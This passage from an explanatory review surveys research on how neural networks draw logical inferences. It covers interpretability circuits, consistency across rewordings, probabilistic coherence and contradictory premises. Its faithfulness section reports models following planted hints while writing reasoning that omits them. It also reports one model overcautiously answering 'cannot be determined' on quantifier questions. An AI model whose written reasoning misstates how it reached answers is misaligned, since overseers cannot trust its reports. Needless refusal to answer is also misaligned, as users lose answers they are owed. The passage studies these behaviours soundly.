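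The second side has the stronger argument about architecture, since a standard transformer can learn to write long and mostly valid derivations without built-in logical rules. The first side is right that these experiments don't show logic arising without an outside standard of correctness. The experiments also don't show whether the network produces valid steps by applying a general rule or a collection of special cases.

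## What trained networks compute when they draw an inference

Two networks can give the same answers to every test question but compute them differently. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's parts produce its output. Researchers in this field investigate how a network draws an inference by changing its internal activity and observing the effect on its answers.

### Activation patching

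In a transformer, each position in the text has a list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Attention heads copy information from one position to another. The feed-forward part of a layer transforms the numbers at each position separately. The numbers a component produces on a given input are called its activations.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the network into another. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use pairs of prompts like this one:

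- **Clean:** A is true, B is false, C = (not A or not B). C is... (The right answer is "true".)
- **Corrupted:** A is true, B is true, C = (not A or not B). C is... (The right answer is "false".)

With made-up probabilities, the method works as follows.

1. Run the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt. Suppose the network gives "true" a probability of 0.1.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one attention head with its output from the clean run.
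4. Compare the answers. If the probability of "true" rises to 0.7, that head carries information about B that affects the answer.

The method can only detect what differs between the two prompts. This pair helps locate where the network handles the value of B, but studying how it handles "or" requires a pair that differs in that word. Researchers also use ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero or an average, to test whether the network needs that component. They call a group of components that produces a behaviour a circuit, and they test whether the group is enough to produce it by disabling the other components.

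### A network that works backwards from the goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) traces a complete procedure in a small transformer. Each problem lists the edges of a tree with 16 nodes, and the network has to give the path from the root to a goal. An edge from 3 to 7 works like the rule "if 3, then 7", so a path is a chain of definite clauses with one condition each. The network had six layers with one attention head each. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the correct full path for 99.7% of new trees.

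Suppose the edges include 3→7, 7→12 and 12→5, the root is 3 and the goal is 5. The network finds the first step like this:

1. The head in layer 1 copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, which links the two. The network also copies the goal, 5, to the last position in the text.
2. The head in layer 2 finds the edge that ends in 5 and copies its start, 12, to the last position.
3. The head in layer 3 does the same for 12 and gets 7.
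4. The node above 7 is the root, so the network outputs 7.

This is backward chaining, which starts from the conclusion and looks for rules that lead to it. Brinkmann and colleagues tested their account by swapping a head's output between trees. If the head in layer 3 supplies the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between trees that have the same node there. With these swaps, the network kept nearly all its accuracy on paths of up to five steps.

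The limit is five steps because the first layer only prepares the edges. For longer paths, the network also works upwards from other nodes at the same time and joins the pieces. Its last two layers add a rule of thumb that favours children of the current node that have children of their own. The network therefore learned both a procedure and a shortcut, which can't be inferred from its score of 99.7%. The experiment doesn't test the network on new symbols, since all the trees used the same set of node labels.

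*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, a 2025 theoretical paper, constructs a one-layer transformer that uses a chain of thought to solve similar problems, writing down one node at a time.

### Combining facts stored in the weights

Brinkmann's network got its premises from the prompt. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied whether a network can combine facts it has memorized, without writing out any steps. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. The researchers invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, then trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts and about 274,000 two-step combinations of them.

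After about 14,000 training steps, the network answered over 99% of the training questions correctly but had never got more than 9.2% of new combinations right. Its accuracy on new combinations approached 100% only after about 50 times as much training. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Patching revealed a two-stage circuit. The lower layers look up the first fact and store "Michelle", then the upper layers look up her year of birth. Before the improvement, the network had mostly memorized the combinations. Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much each solution has to store. Memorizing everything means storing about 314,000 items, while the two-stage circuit needs at most two copies of the 40,000 facts. Training penalizes large weights, which in the long run favours the circuit that stores less.

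However, the second copy, in the upper layers, contains only facts that served as the second step of an inference in training. In training, 5% of the facts appeared only on their own, never in combinations, and accuracy on questions that combined them stayed at zero even after two million training steps. The network could combine other facts but not these, though it knew each one, which is the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn called "punctate".

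The gap disappeared when the task was to compare two entities by an attribute such as age. The lower layers could look up both ages in parallel, so one copy of the facts was enough. Sharing weights between layers also improved accuracy on the two-step questions.

Later work disputes the role of very long training. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that share weights between layers and found that they follow the same reasoning path on familiar data with or without grokking. It also found that grokking doesn't guarantee a general circuit and that one can form without it.

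### Finding rules and facts in language models

Language models learn from ordinary text, so their circuits are better evidence of what networks learn without exercises designed to teach inference. *A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) studied problems such as: "A or B implies C. D implies E. A is true. B is false. D is true. What is the truth value of C?" Given a few worked examples, Gemma-2-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, wrote a correct short proof about 83% of the time.

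The proof should begin with "A is true". If the question is about E instead, it should begin with "D is true". By patching between the two versions, the researchers identified four groups of attention heads that determine the first letter:

| Heads | What they do | Where their attention goes |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | Find the rule that concludes C | Over 85% to the conclusion of that rule |
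| Mover | Carry the information to where the answer begins | About 50% to the C in the question |
| Fact-processing | Find the relevant fact | About 60% to "A is true" |
| Decision | Select the letter to write | About 80% to the A in that fact |

The circuit has only 13 heads. When the researchers held every other head at the activity it had on the question about E, these 13 still produced 94% of the model's usual preference for A over D. Without the fact-processing heads, the figure fell to 17%, and without any one of the other groups, the model preferred D.

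Mistral-7B and the larger Gemma-2-27B had similar circuits, but Gemma also had attention heads that respond to "and" and "or". Three-layer transformers trained only on this task were almost perfectly accurate even though they did not keep the steps separate, so accurate inference doesn't require that separation.

Chen and colleagues extended this work to 11 logical rules, one- and two-step problems, and four models. In all four models, the facts mattered most in early layers, the formula in middle layers, and the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the facts came after the formula.

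The evidence for specialized heads was less uniform across models. In Qwen3-14B, ablating 64 heads that fetch facts lowered the probability of the right answer, relative to the wrong one, by 0.74, while ablating heads with no assigned role raised it by 0.04. But in Mistral-7B, ablating such unassigned heads also seriously impaired performance, and in Llama-3.1-8B, the effects of the different kinds of head were hard to tell apart. The analysis included only problems where the model answered both versions correctly, so it doesn't cover failures.

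Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, examined four models while they wrote out a derivation in a symbolic format. They identified attention heads involved in choosing a premise, deciding whether a step needs another premise, and choosing a rule. Ablating these heads, about 3% of the total, reduced the share of correct steps to almost zero in every model. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads did much less harm.

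Ablating the same heads also lowered accuracy on two existing tests of deduction. Phi-4's accuracy fell to 44.6% on a test with two possible answers and 29.2% on one with three, which is no better than guessing. The models kept writing in the right format, but the steps were wrong. Scores on a general-knowledge test also fell more than with random ablation, so these heads aren't used only for logic.

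These three studies explain how models find and copy information better than they explain how models work out what follows from it. In Hong and colleagues' problem, the model can copy the first letter of its proof from the prompt, but it has to compute a truth value to evaluate "not A or not B". Chen and colleagues found that feed-forward parts contribute to this evaluation but could not determine what those parts compute.

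### A syllogism solved by crossing out a term

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, found a less general routine in GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019. The task was to complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The model arrives at C in four stages:

1. Some heads match "A are" with the first premise and favour B, the word that followed it there.
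2. Other heads detect that B occurs twice.
3. A head in layer 11 uses this to make B less likely.
4. Later heads copy C to the end of the text, and C becomes the most likely answer.

Crossing out the repeated term, B, gives the right answer here, but the conclusion is valid because everything in A is in B and everything in B is in C. Kim and colleagues describe the circuit as correcting an error and conclude that it lacks abstract logical primitives.

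The circuit still worked when numbers replaced the letters and "each" replaced "all". The model scored at least 60% on four of the 15 valid forms of syllogism, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four. The model scored between 4% and 59% on the other forms, so the circuit is far from a general method for solving syllogisms.

With real words instead of letters, the circuit was sufficient when the premises were true, but not when they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Changing the first term should not affect the choice between the other two. With letters, it had almost no effect on average, but with words, it weakened the model's preference for the right answer. Other heads were apparently contributing associations with the words.

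Much larger models provide similar evidence. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* identified one pattern of activity for "valid" and another for "plausible". The two patterns were very similar, and the more similar they were in a model, the stronger its belief bias. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the plausibility pattern could also change the model's judgements of validity.

### A general procedure or a narrow routine

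The best evidence for a learned procedure is that some attention heads find an item by its role in the problem and copy it, whatever it is. In Hong's circuit, the item could be any letter. This ability is much of what Marcus wanted from a system with variables, and ordinary training produced it. The finding counts against the view that networks rely only on surface features such as the number of rules.

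The limits of the mechanisms researchers have traced suggest that networks learn narrow routines. Brinkmann's network falls back on a rule of thumb for long paths, Wang's can't combine some of its facts, and GPT-2's circuit handles only some syllogisms. Finding one circuit also doesn't rule out others. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) cites studies in which several distinct circuits could produce the same behaviour, so a model might use one circuit for letters and another for familiar words.

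The evidence suggests that trained networks use a learned procedure for short problems with arbitrary symbols, and a mix of procedure and associations for arguments in everyday words. None of these circuits implements a general rule of inference that works for every form and length of argument.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the written steps rather than directly. One test is to alter the steps and see whether the answer changes.

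A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects why the model chose its answer, and valid reasoning can be unfaithful. Suppose a prompt hints that the answer is "yes", and the model picks "yes" because of the hint but writes a valid proof that doesn't mention it. A logic checker would accept the proof. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues, among others, in which models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), unfaithful reasoning also occurs in natural settings without planted hints, at rates that depend on the model and the task.

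Reasoning models sometimes keep writing after they have settled on an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) trained simple classifiers called probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' activations. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could predict the answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. Stopping the models once a probe predicted the answer with high confidence cut the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy.

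On hard, multi-step science questions, the saving was only 30%, and Boppana and colleagues found signs of genuine reasoning. When the models wrote that they were changing course, the probes usually also showed a large change in the predicted answer. This agrees with other findings, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

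In long deductions, a model probably relies on the steps it writes. In Vompa and Tammet's tests, Qwen 3 needed written steps to solve the deeper label-priority puzzles, so its written conclusions must have contributed to its answers. On short problems, a model may already have its answer before it writes any steps, so the text is weaker evidence of how it reached that answer.

The steps a model writes can contribute to its answer without describing everything that happened inside the model. In the problem from Hong and colleagues, Gemma finds the rule before the fact, but writes the fact first in its proof. The proof correctly supports the answer but doesn't record the search that produced its first word.

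## Whether models agree with themselves across equivalent questions

A model might answer a question through a sound derivation that it really used, yet give an incompatible answer when the question is reworded. Most tests of reasoning don't measure this because they use only one wording per question. As the first section showed, a model that is usually right can still contradict itself. If one wording is harder than the other, the contradictions can be frequent, and accuracy on the easier wording won't reveal them.

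### Five versions of one question

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) introduces CRTBench, a test of whether models answer equivalent questions consistently. It has 350 families of questions, 50 in each of seven categories, such as syllogisms, nested negation and quantifiers ("all" and "some"). Each family has a base question and four reformulations, which the model must answer with "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". In one family, the premises are that the ground is wet if it is raining and that it is raining, and the base question is whether the ground is wet.

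| Transformation | What changes | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contrapositive | The rule becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining" | Yes |
| Double negation | The question becomes "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" | Yes |
| Negation flip | The question becomes "Is the ground not wet?" | No |
| Passive voice | The question becomes "Is the ground made wet?" | Yes |

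Some families instead reword a quantifier or use De Morgan's laws, which turn "not both A and B" into "not A or not B". The main measure is family consistency, the share of families in which the model gets all five answers right. This is stricter than logical consistency, because a model would fail if its five answers were compatible but wrong.

The last three columns of the table below show the share of families in which the model correctly answered both the base question and that column's reformulation.

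| Model | Base question | Whole family | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
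| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.7% |

If GPT-5.4-mini made independent errors at its base rate on all five versions, it would get about 95% (0.989^5) of the families right. It got 60.3%, so most of its errors must be in the reformulations. The contrapositive accounts for the most errors. The model failed 80 of the 290 families that include one, out of 139 failed families in total.

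The scores for the separate transformations imply that GPT-5.4-mini got about 9% of all 1,750 questions wrong. Random errors at that rate would leave 0.91^5, or about 62%, of families without a mistake, which is close to the actual 60.3%. The gap between 98.9% and 60.3% therefore comes mainly from harder wordings, and the model contradicts itself because it can draw an inference when it is worded one way but not another.

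The contrapositive version is also harder for people. The base question needs only modus ponens, which infers Q from "if P, then Q" and P. To answer the contrapositive version, the reasoner has to notice that rain rules out dry ground. This takes modus tollens, which infers "not P" from "if P, then Q" and "not Q". *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* cites research in which about 100% of people drew the first inference and about 60% drew the second. Those problems used abstract rules about letters and numbers on cards, so the figures aren't directly comparable with results on CRTBench, which Gu and Chen did not give to people.

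The Wason selection task, the card puzzle described earlier, depends on the same step. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports that 19.0% of people chose correctly in a modified English version, compared with 84.9% of ChatGPT's attempts, 98.3% of Claude's and 100% of Gemini's. But ChatGPT's score was only 45.3% in Russian. The logic is the same in both languages, so this is also a failure of consistency.

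### The uneven effect of more reasoning

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency from 60.3% to 85.4%, while a prompt telling it to think step by step raised it only to 61.7%. The larger GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% with high effort because a rise from 50% to 94% on nested negation, such as "it is not the case that it is not true that...", offset a fall from 92% to 20% on quantifiers.

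Gu and Chen attribute the fall to excessive caution. On the 250 quantifier questions, GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" 5 times without reasoning and 119 times with it, and all of these answers were wrong according to the answer key. Without the quantifier families, the model's consistency would have risen from 85.7% to 97.7%.

Some of these answers may be defensible, depending on how the questions were worded. In modern logic, "all unicorns have horns" does not entail "some unicorns have horns", because if there are no unicorns, the first statement is true and the second is false. If the questions required that inference, a careful logician would also answer "cannot be determined". Gu and Chen describe the inferences as valid but give no example from this category.

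However, ambiguous wording can't explain everything. The model gave this answer to 24 of the 50 base questions, 38 of the double negations, 26 of the negation flips and 26 of the reworded quantifiers, but only 5 of the contrapositives. So in at least 19 families, it declined to answer the base question but gave a definite answer to the contrapositive. If the two versions are equivalent, at least one of those answers is wrong, regardless of the answer key.

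The questions in CRTBench may not all be equivalent. Gu and Chen checked all the families by hand but did not measure whether independent reviewers agreed, and some of their printed examples don't fit their labels. In one family, the base question asks whether an animal that is a mammal must be a dog. The "negation flip" asks whether we can rule out that it is a dog. The right answer to both is "no", so the second question isn't the negation of the first. This weakens the claim that CRTBench isolates the effect of each logical operation, though a wrong answer to either question is still an error. The questions also come from templates, and Gu and Chen used a single prompt for the main results.

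### A verdict and the answers behind it

People who use a model at work may ask it for details and then for an overall judgement. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, tested models on both kinds of request, using the standard method for deciding whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its results. The method has 22 short questions, and fixed rules turn the answers into a risk rating in each of five areas. The worst of these ratings normally becomes the overall rating.

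The researchers compared the ratings a model gave directly with those implied by its short answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.88% on identifying which short questions applied, but its overall rating was consistent with its short answers in only 45.13% of cases. In the five areas, its ratings matched its answers 95%, 58%, 88%, 97% and 99% of the time. These rates multiply to 47%, so the 45.13% is about what independent errors would produce, and most of the shortfall comes from the area with the 58% rate. Some mismatches may also reflect poor knowledge of the official rules, without which the short answers don't imply any particular rating.

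### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) found that even the way a question expresses a single negation can affect models' answers. They gave 29 models problems about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, if Savir must be at the party, is it incorrect that he will probably be there? The right answer is "no", whether the question says "incorrect" or "not correct".

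The models were right 52.3% of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 33.6% of the time when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 78.1% to 20.8%. Four of the weaker models did slightly better when the question used "not".

These results don't show that the models can't handle negation, because the negated questions are ambiguous. English speakers often say "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement, and a "yes" then means the statement is correct. Sonnet answered "yes" to 84.5% of the questions with "not" and 23.5% of those without it, as we would expect if it read the negated questions as invitations to agree. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity but did not test how people answer the questions. They also switched off the models' reasoning or set it as low as possible.

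The answer key also wrongly treats a conclusion as false when it merely doesn't follow from the premise. For example, if Savir might be at the party, he may or may not be likely to be there. But when the question is whether it is false that he will probably be there, the key requires "yes". This may be why Gemma 4 31B got about 98% of the questions without negation right, for both valid and invalid inferences, but only 37.2% of the negated questions about invalid inferences.

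The questions without negation are therefore better evidence. Hasan and colleagues took the lower of each model's scores on valid and invalid inferences, and only 10 of the 29 models scored above 50%. Many of the others, most of them small, tended to give the same answer whatever the problem. Qwen3 0.6B, for example, accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences and 97% of the invalid ones.

People also make mistakes with negation. For *CONDAQA*, Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) had crowdworkers take Wikipedia passages that contained a negation and edit each in three ways. One edit kept the meaning, another changed what the negation applied to, and the third removed it. People answered 91.49% of the questions about these passages correctly and were consistent on 81% of the groups of related questions. The best model at the time answered 73.26% correctly and was consistent on 42.18% of the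 groups.

If people's errors were independent, they would have answered all four versions of a passage correctly in about 70% of the groups. They scored higher, which suggests that their mistakes tend to fall on the same difficult questions. Their score is also slightly inflated, because the researchers kept mainly questions on which at least four of five people agreed.

### Consistency between probabilities

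Logic also restricts how confident a reasoner can be. If P1 entails P2, then P2 is true in every case where P1 is, so P2 must be at least as probable. Someone who is 90% sure that Rex is a golden retriever should be at least 90% sure that he is a dog.

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, applied this rule to models trained only to predict text. After the words "A Golden Retriever is a", a model should support "mammal" at least as strongly as "dog", because being a dog entails being a mammal. But the raw probabilities of the next word aren't suitable for this comparison because they must add up to one, so any probability that goes to "dog" is unavailable to "mammal". The researchers raised each probability by an amount that depended on how many plausible continuations there were, and treated the result as the probability that the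 word is acceptable there.

Let p1 and p2 be these probabilities for "dog" and "mammal". The probability that "if P1, then P2" holds, treating the two as independent, is

1 − p1(1 − p2)

If both were coin tosses, this would be 0.75, so the model passes if it scores higher. These are the results for the Gemma 3 family:

| Parameters | Passed | Conclusion more probable than premise | Average p2 − p1 |
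|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 75.4% | 64.7% | +0.17 |
| 1 billion | 57.8% | 49.5% | −0.02 |
| 4 billion | 44.1% | 34.7% | −0.19 |
| 12 billion | 38.3% | 30.1% | −0.24 |

Larger models did worse, and the pass rate also tended to fall with size in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Richardson and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean larger models are worse reasoners overall, since they may distribute probability differently. One reason for caution is that the formula passes any model whose p1 is below 0.25, so a small model that hasn't learned that golden retrievers are dogs can pass without respecting the entailment.

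That doesn't explain the last two columns, which compare the probabilities directly. A likely explanation is that people write that a golden retriever is a dog far more often than they write that it is a mammal, and a model that predicts text better learns this difference. The test therefore seems to measure partly how often people write a statement and only partly whether the model would label it as true.

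Models of every size did poorly on negation. Exactly one of "A Golden Retriever is a dog" and "A Golden Retriever is not a dog" should be acceptable, so a model passed only if it scored one above 0.5 and the other below. No model passed on more than 23.1% of such pairs.

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) used this method with a reasoning model from the Qwen family, asking each question 16 times. Some questions needed two steps, such as finding out who someone's wife is and then when she was born. An easier version supplied the first answer. The model should be at least as confident on the easier version, but it was less confident on that version for 31.0% of the questions. Its confidence also differed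 by an average of 16 points between two wordings of the same factual question.

With only 16 samples, some of these reversals must be due to chance. Asking the model for its confidence as a number gave a rate that looked much better, 4.9%, but only because its answers nearly always expressed near certainty.

### Current models and people

The most recent evidence comes from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, who asked seven models for probabilities directly. Suppose a model reads a news source's record and judges that the source is careful with probability 0.7. It also judges that a report is true with probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The overall probability that the report is true must then be

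0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answer differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points from the figure its other answers implied, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had the largest gap, equivalent to about nine points near a probability of 50%. This is the reverse of what Richardson and colleagues found, and Potash's test doesn't depend on how often people write a particular word.

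Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from persistent contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. GLM's mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but Gemini's persisted across wordings. More reasoning did not guarantee coherence. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer and DeepSeek V4-Pro about 16,900, yet DeepSeek had persistent contradictions on a few problems. The comparison covers only 95 problems, but in every model larger gaps went with less accurate answers, so a user who doesn't know the right answer could treat a large gap as a warning sign.

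*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with people. Before the 2020 presidential election, 553 Americans estimated how likely each candidate was to win certain states, and GPT-5 later answered the same questions. A candidate who wins both Ohio and Michigan has won Ohio, so winning both can't be more probable than winning Ohio. People broke this rule in 58.5% of their judgements about such combinations, and GPT-5 in 18.8%. People also rated the combination as more probable than either of its parts in over a third of these cases, which GPT-5 almost never did.

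The gap was even wider for estimates of the two candidates' chances in the same state. On average, people's two estimates added up to a total 25 points away from 100%, while GPT-5's added up to almost exactly 100%. But the researchers asked these questions together at the start and let GPT-5 see its seven most recent answers, so it could often subtract its earlier estimate from 100. People had to rely on memory and gave quick estimates on a slider. The comparison is still strong evidence that inconsistency alone doesn't distinguish language models from people.

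Some newer models have nearly stopped breaking the rule about combinations. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports no violations in English for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, and rates of 5% and 10% for two other models. But on another test, where the probability should move steadily in one direction as a dose increases, all five gave answers in the wrong order in 28% to 33% of cases. That expectation depends partly on knowledge of the world, so a reversal isn't always a logical error. Still, the rule about combinations is a standard textbook example, and a model could have learned it from text without becoming coherent in general.

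## What models do when the premises contradict each other

The previous section covered contradictions between a model's own answers. A model can also receive contradictory premises, for example when two documents in its prompt disagree. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so skill at inference doesn't settle how the model should respond. Researchers who test models on contradictory premises therefore have to decide what counts as the right answer, and they have made different choices.

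### What a correct response would be

In the alarm puzzle, the rules and facts entail that the guard woke, while the log records that he did not. A reasoner could respond to this in at least four ways:

| Response | Did the guard wake? | Did the siren sound? | Is Lisbon in Norway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion: infer everything | Yes and no | Yes and no | Yes and no |
| Halting: infer nothing | No answer | No answer | No answer |
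| Ranking: trust the rule about the guard least | No | Yes | No answer |
| Paraconsistent reasoning: contain the contradiction | Yes and no | Yes | No answer |

Halting is safe, but it discards the conclusion about the siren, even though nothing in the log contradicts it. Ranking gives the most useful answers if there is a good reason for the ranking.

In 1977, the logician Nuel Belnap worked out a paraconsistent method for a computer that receives incomplete or conflicting information. The computer records separately whether anything supports a proposition and whether anything denies it, so each proposition has one of four values (supported, denied, both or neither). Suppose the log also records that the dog did not bark, and the computer applies each rule by passing support from the conditions to the conclusion.

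| Proposition | Support | Denial | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The siren sounded | Rule 1 | None | True |
| The dog barked | None | The log | False |
| The guard woke | Rule 2 | The log | Both |
| The police came | None | None | Neither |

"Not" swaps the two records, so whatever counts against A supports "not A". An "or" statement has support if at least one side does. An argument is valid if its conclusion has support whenever all its premises do.

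The proof about Lisbon now fails at its last step. "The guard woke or Lisbon is in Norway" has support because "the guard woke" does. "The guard did not wake" also has support, from the log. But nothing supports "Lisbon is in Norway", so the argument has supported premises and an unsupported conclusion. The butler argument has the same form, so it is no longer valid in general either, although it is still reliable when the premises don't conflict.

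In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) built such a reasoner with a language model as its source of information. For each simple statement, the system prompts the model to verify it and, separately, to refute it. A statement gets the value "both" if the model can do both, and "neither" if it can do neither. For example, the model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, since people disagree about who discovered it. The full system has nine values because each of the two answers can be positive, negative or unusable. It stores each verdict so that a statement keeps the same value throughout a derivation.

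On items from two factual benchmarks, asking both questions raised the average score across the possible verdicts by about six points, though the system abstained more often. Allen and colleagues also applied the system to a medical database with 228 entered statements and 712 inferred ones. It found 92 contradictions, including one about an inferred claim that opioids are not addictive, and the contradictions did not spread to the rest of the database. People wrote the system's logic, so its success isn't evidence that a network can keep contradictions from spreading by itself.

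### When one premise outranks another

BoardgameQA, which Mehran Kazemi and colleagues published in 2023, was an early test of ranking. As Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas explain in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026), it requires models to settle contradictions by preferences fixed in advance, such as preferring one rule's conclusion to another's. This would be like adding to the alarm puzzle that the log takes precedence over rule 2. This design makes the right answer definite, so a model doesn't have to guess what the tester wants.

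In everyday reasoning, the ranking is usually unstated. In the earlier example of birds and penguins, the more specific generalization takes priority, so the penguin doesn't fly. Reasoning from generalizations that allow exceptions is called default reasoning. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 28 models yes-or-no questions covering 20 patterns of default reasoning and scored the answers against experts' judgements. On the 15 least controversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% and GPT-4 scored 93.5%, but ten models scored near or below the 50% expected from guessing.

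Two of the patterns contain a conflict. In one, birds fly and Tweety is a bird, but Tweety doesn't fly, so the model should not infer that he does. The models got this right 87% of the time on average. In the other, called the Nixon diamond, Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Neither generalization takes priority, so the model should not conclude that Nixon is a pacifist or that he isn't. The Claude models scored above 80% on this pattern, while models in the GPT-4 family ranged from below chance to 100%.

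These scores partly reflect a readiness to answer "yes". From "dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog", one can reasonably infer that David has a tail, and the models answered questions of this kind correctly 80.5% of the time. That conclusion doesn't follow deductively, because some dogs have no tail, but when Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked whether such conclusions followed deductively, the models were right only 25.1% of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the better models' scores by 11 points on average, though it helped GPT-4o. In their written steps, some models treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly", which would lead them to mistake an exception, such as a penguin, for a contradiction.

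All 28 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures say little about current ones.

### Logic Inertia

Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, a study they revised in 2026, tested whether models halt. All their puzzles come from one template. In the basic version, Anne is green or blue. Green people are cold and blue people are cold, so Anne is cold either way. Further rules then make her rough, young and nice. The model has to mark four statements about her as true or false. The researchers changed the puzzle in four ways and recorded the share of puzzles on which a model got every answer right:

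| Version | BERT | Qwen2 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic puzzle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| An unnecessary rule removed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A necessary rule removed | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Contradiction added: "Anne is not cold or not nice" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rules reworded by two to five laws of logic | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

Bao and colleagues call the collapse "Logic Inertia", meaning that the models keep following a familiar derivation after the premises have changed.

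The zero scores depend on a convention, however. If the premises contradict each other, the correct answer to every question is "false", and a single "true" makes the whole puzzle count as wrong. Bao and colleagues don't print their prompts or mention telling the models about this convention. Without it, a model has no obvious reason to mark "Anne is rough" as false, because the statement still follows by the same steps as before. A reasoner who stopped at the contradiction would normally withhold an answer, not deny the statement. In a separate check, the researchers translated a sample of the puzzles into Lean, a proof assistant. For the contradictory puzzles, Lean accepted proofs of all 12 statements that forward chaining could derive, although the main scoring counts these statements as false.

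The drop from 1.00 to about 0.25 when a necessary rule was removed is better evidence of inertia. Removing the rule creates no contradiction, and the models behaved as if it were still there.

GPT-4o scored 56.0% on the contradictory puzzles, measured as the share of 800 separate questions it answered "false". This can't be compared with the small models' scores of zero, which are for whole puzzles answered correctly. Depending on how its errors were distributed, GPT-4o could have got anywhere from none to 56% of the puzzles entirely right. Guessing would score 50% on the separate questions, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, scored 43.9%.

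GPT-4o's written reasoning is more informative than its score. Given "A implies B", "A" and "not B", the model often noted the conflict while checking the premises but still concluded B. It is unclear whether it had been given any reason to stop after finding a contradiction.

### Training a model to halt

Bao and colleagues then trained models to check the premises before deducing anything. The training has four stages:

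1. **Imitation.** The model learns from 11,200 examples in which every answer begins by verifying the facts.
2. **Preference.** For each contradictory puzzle, the model sees one answer that halts and one that continues. Training makes the first more likely relative to the second.
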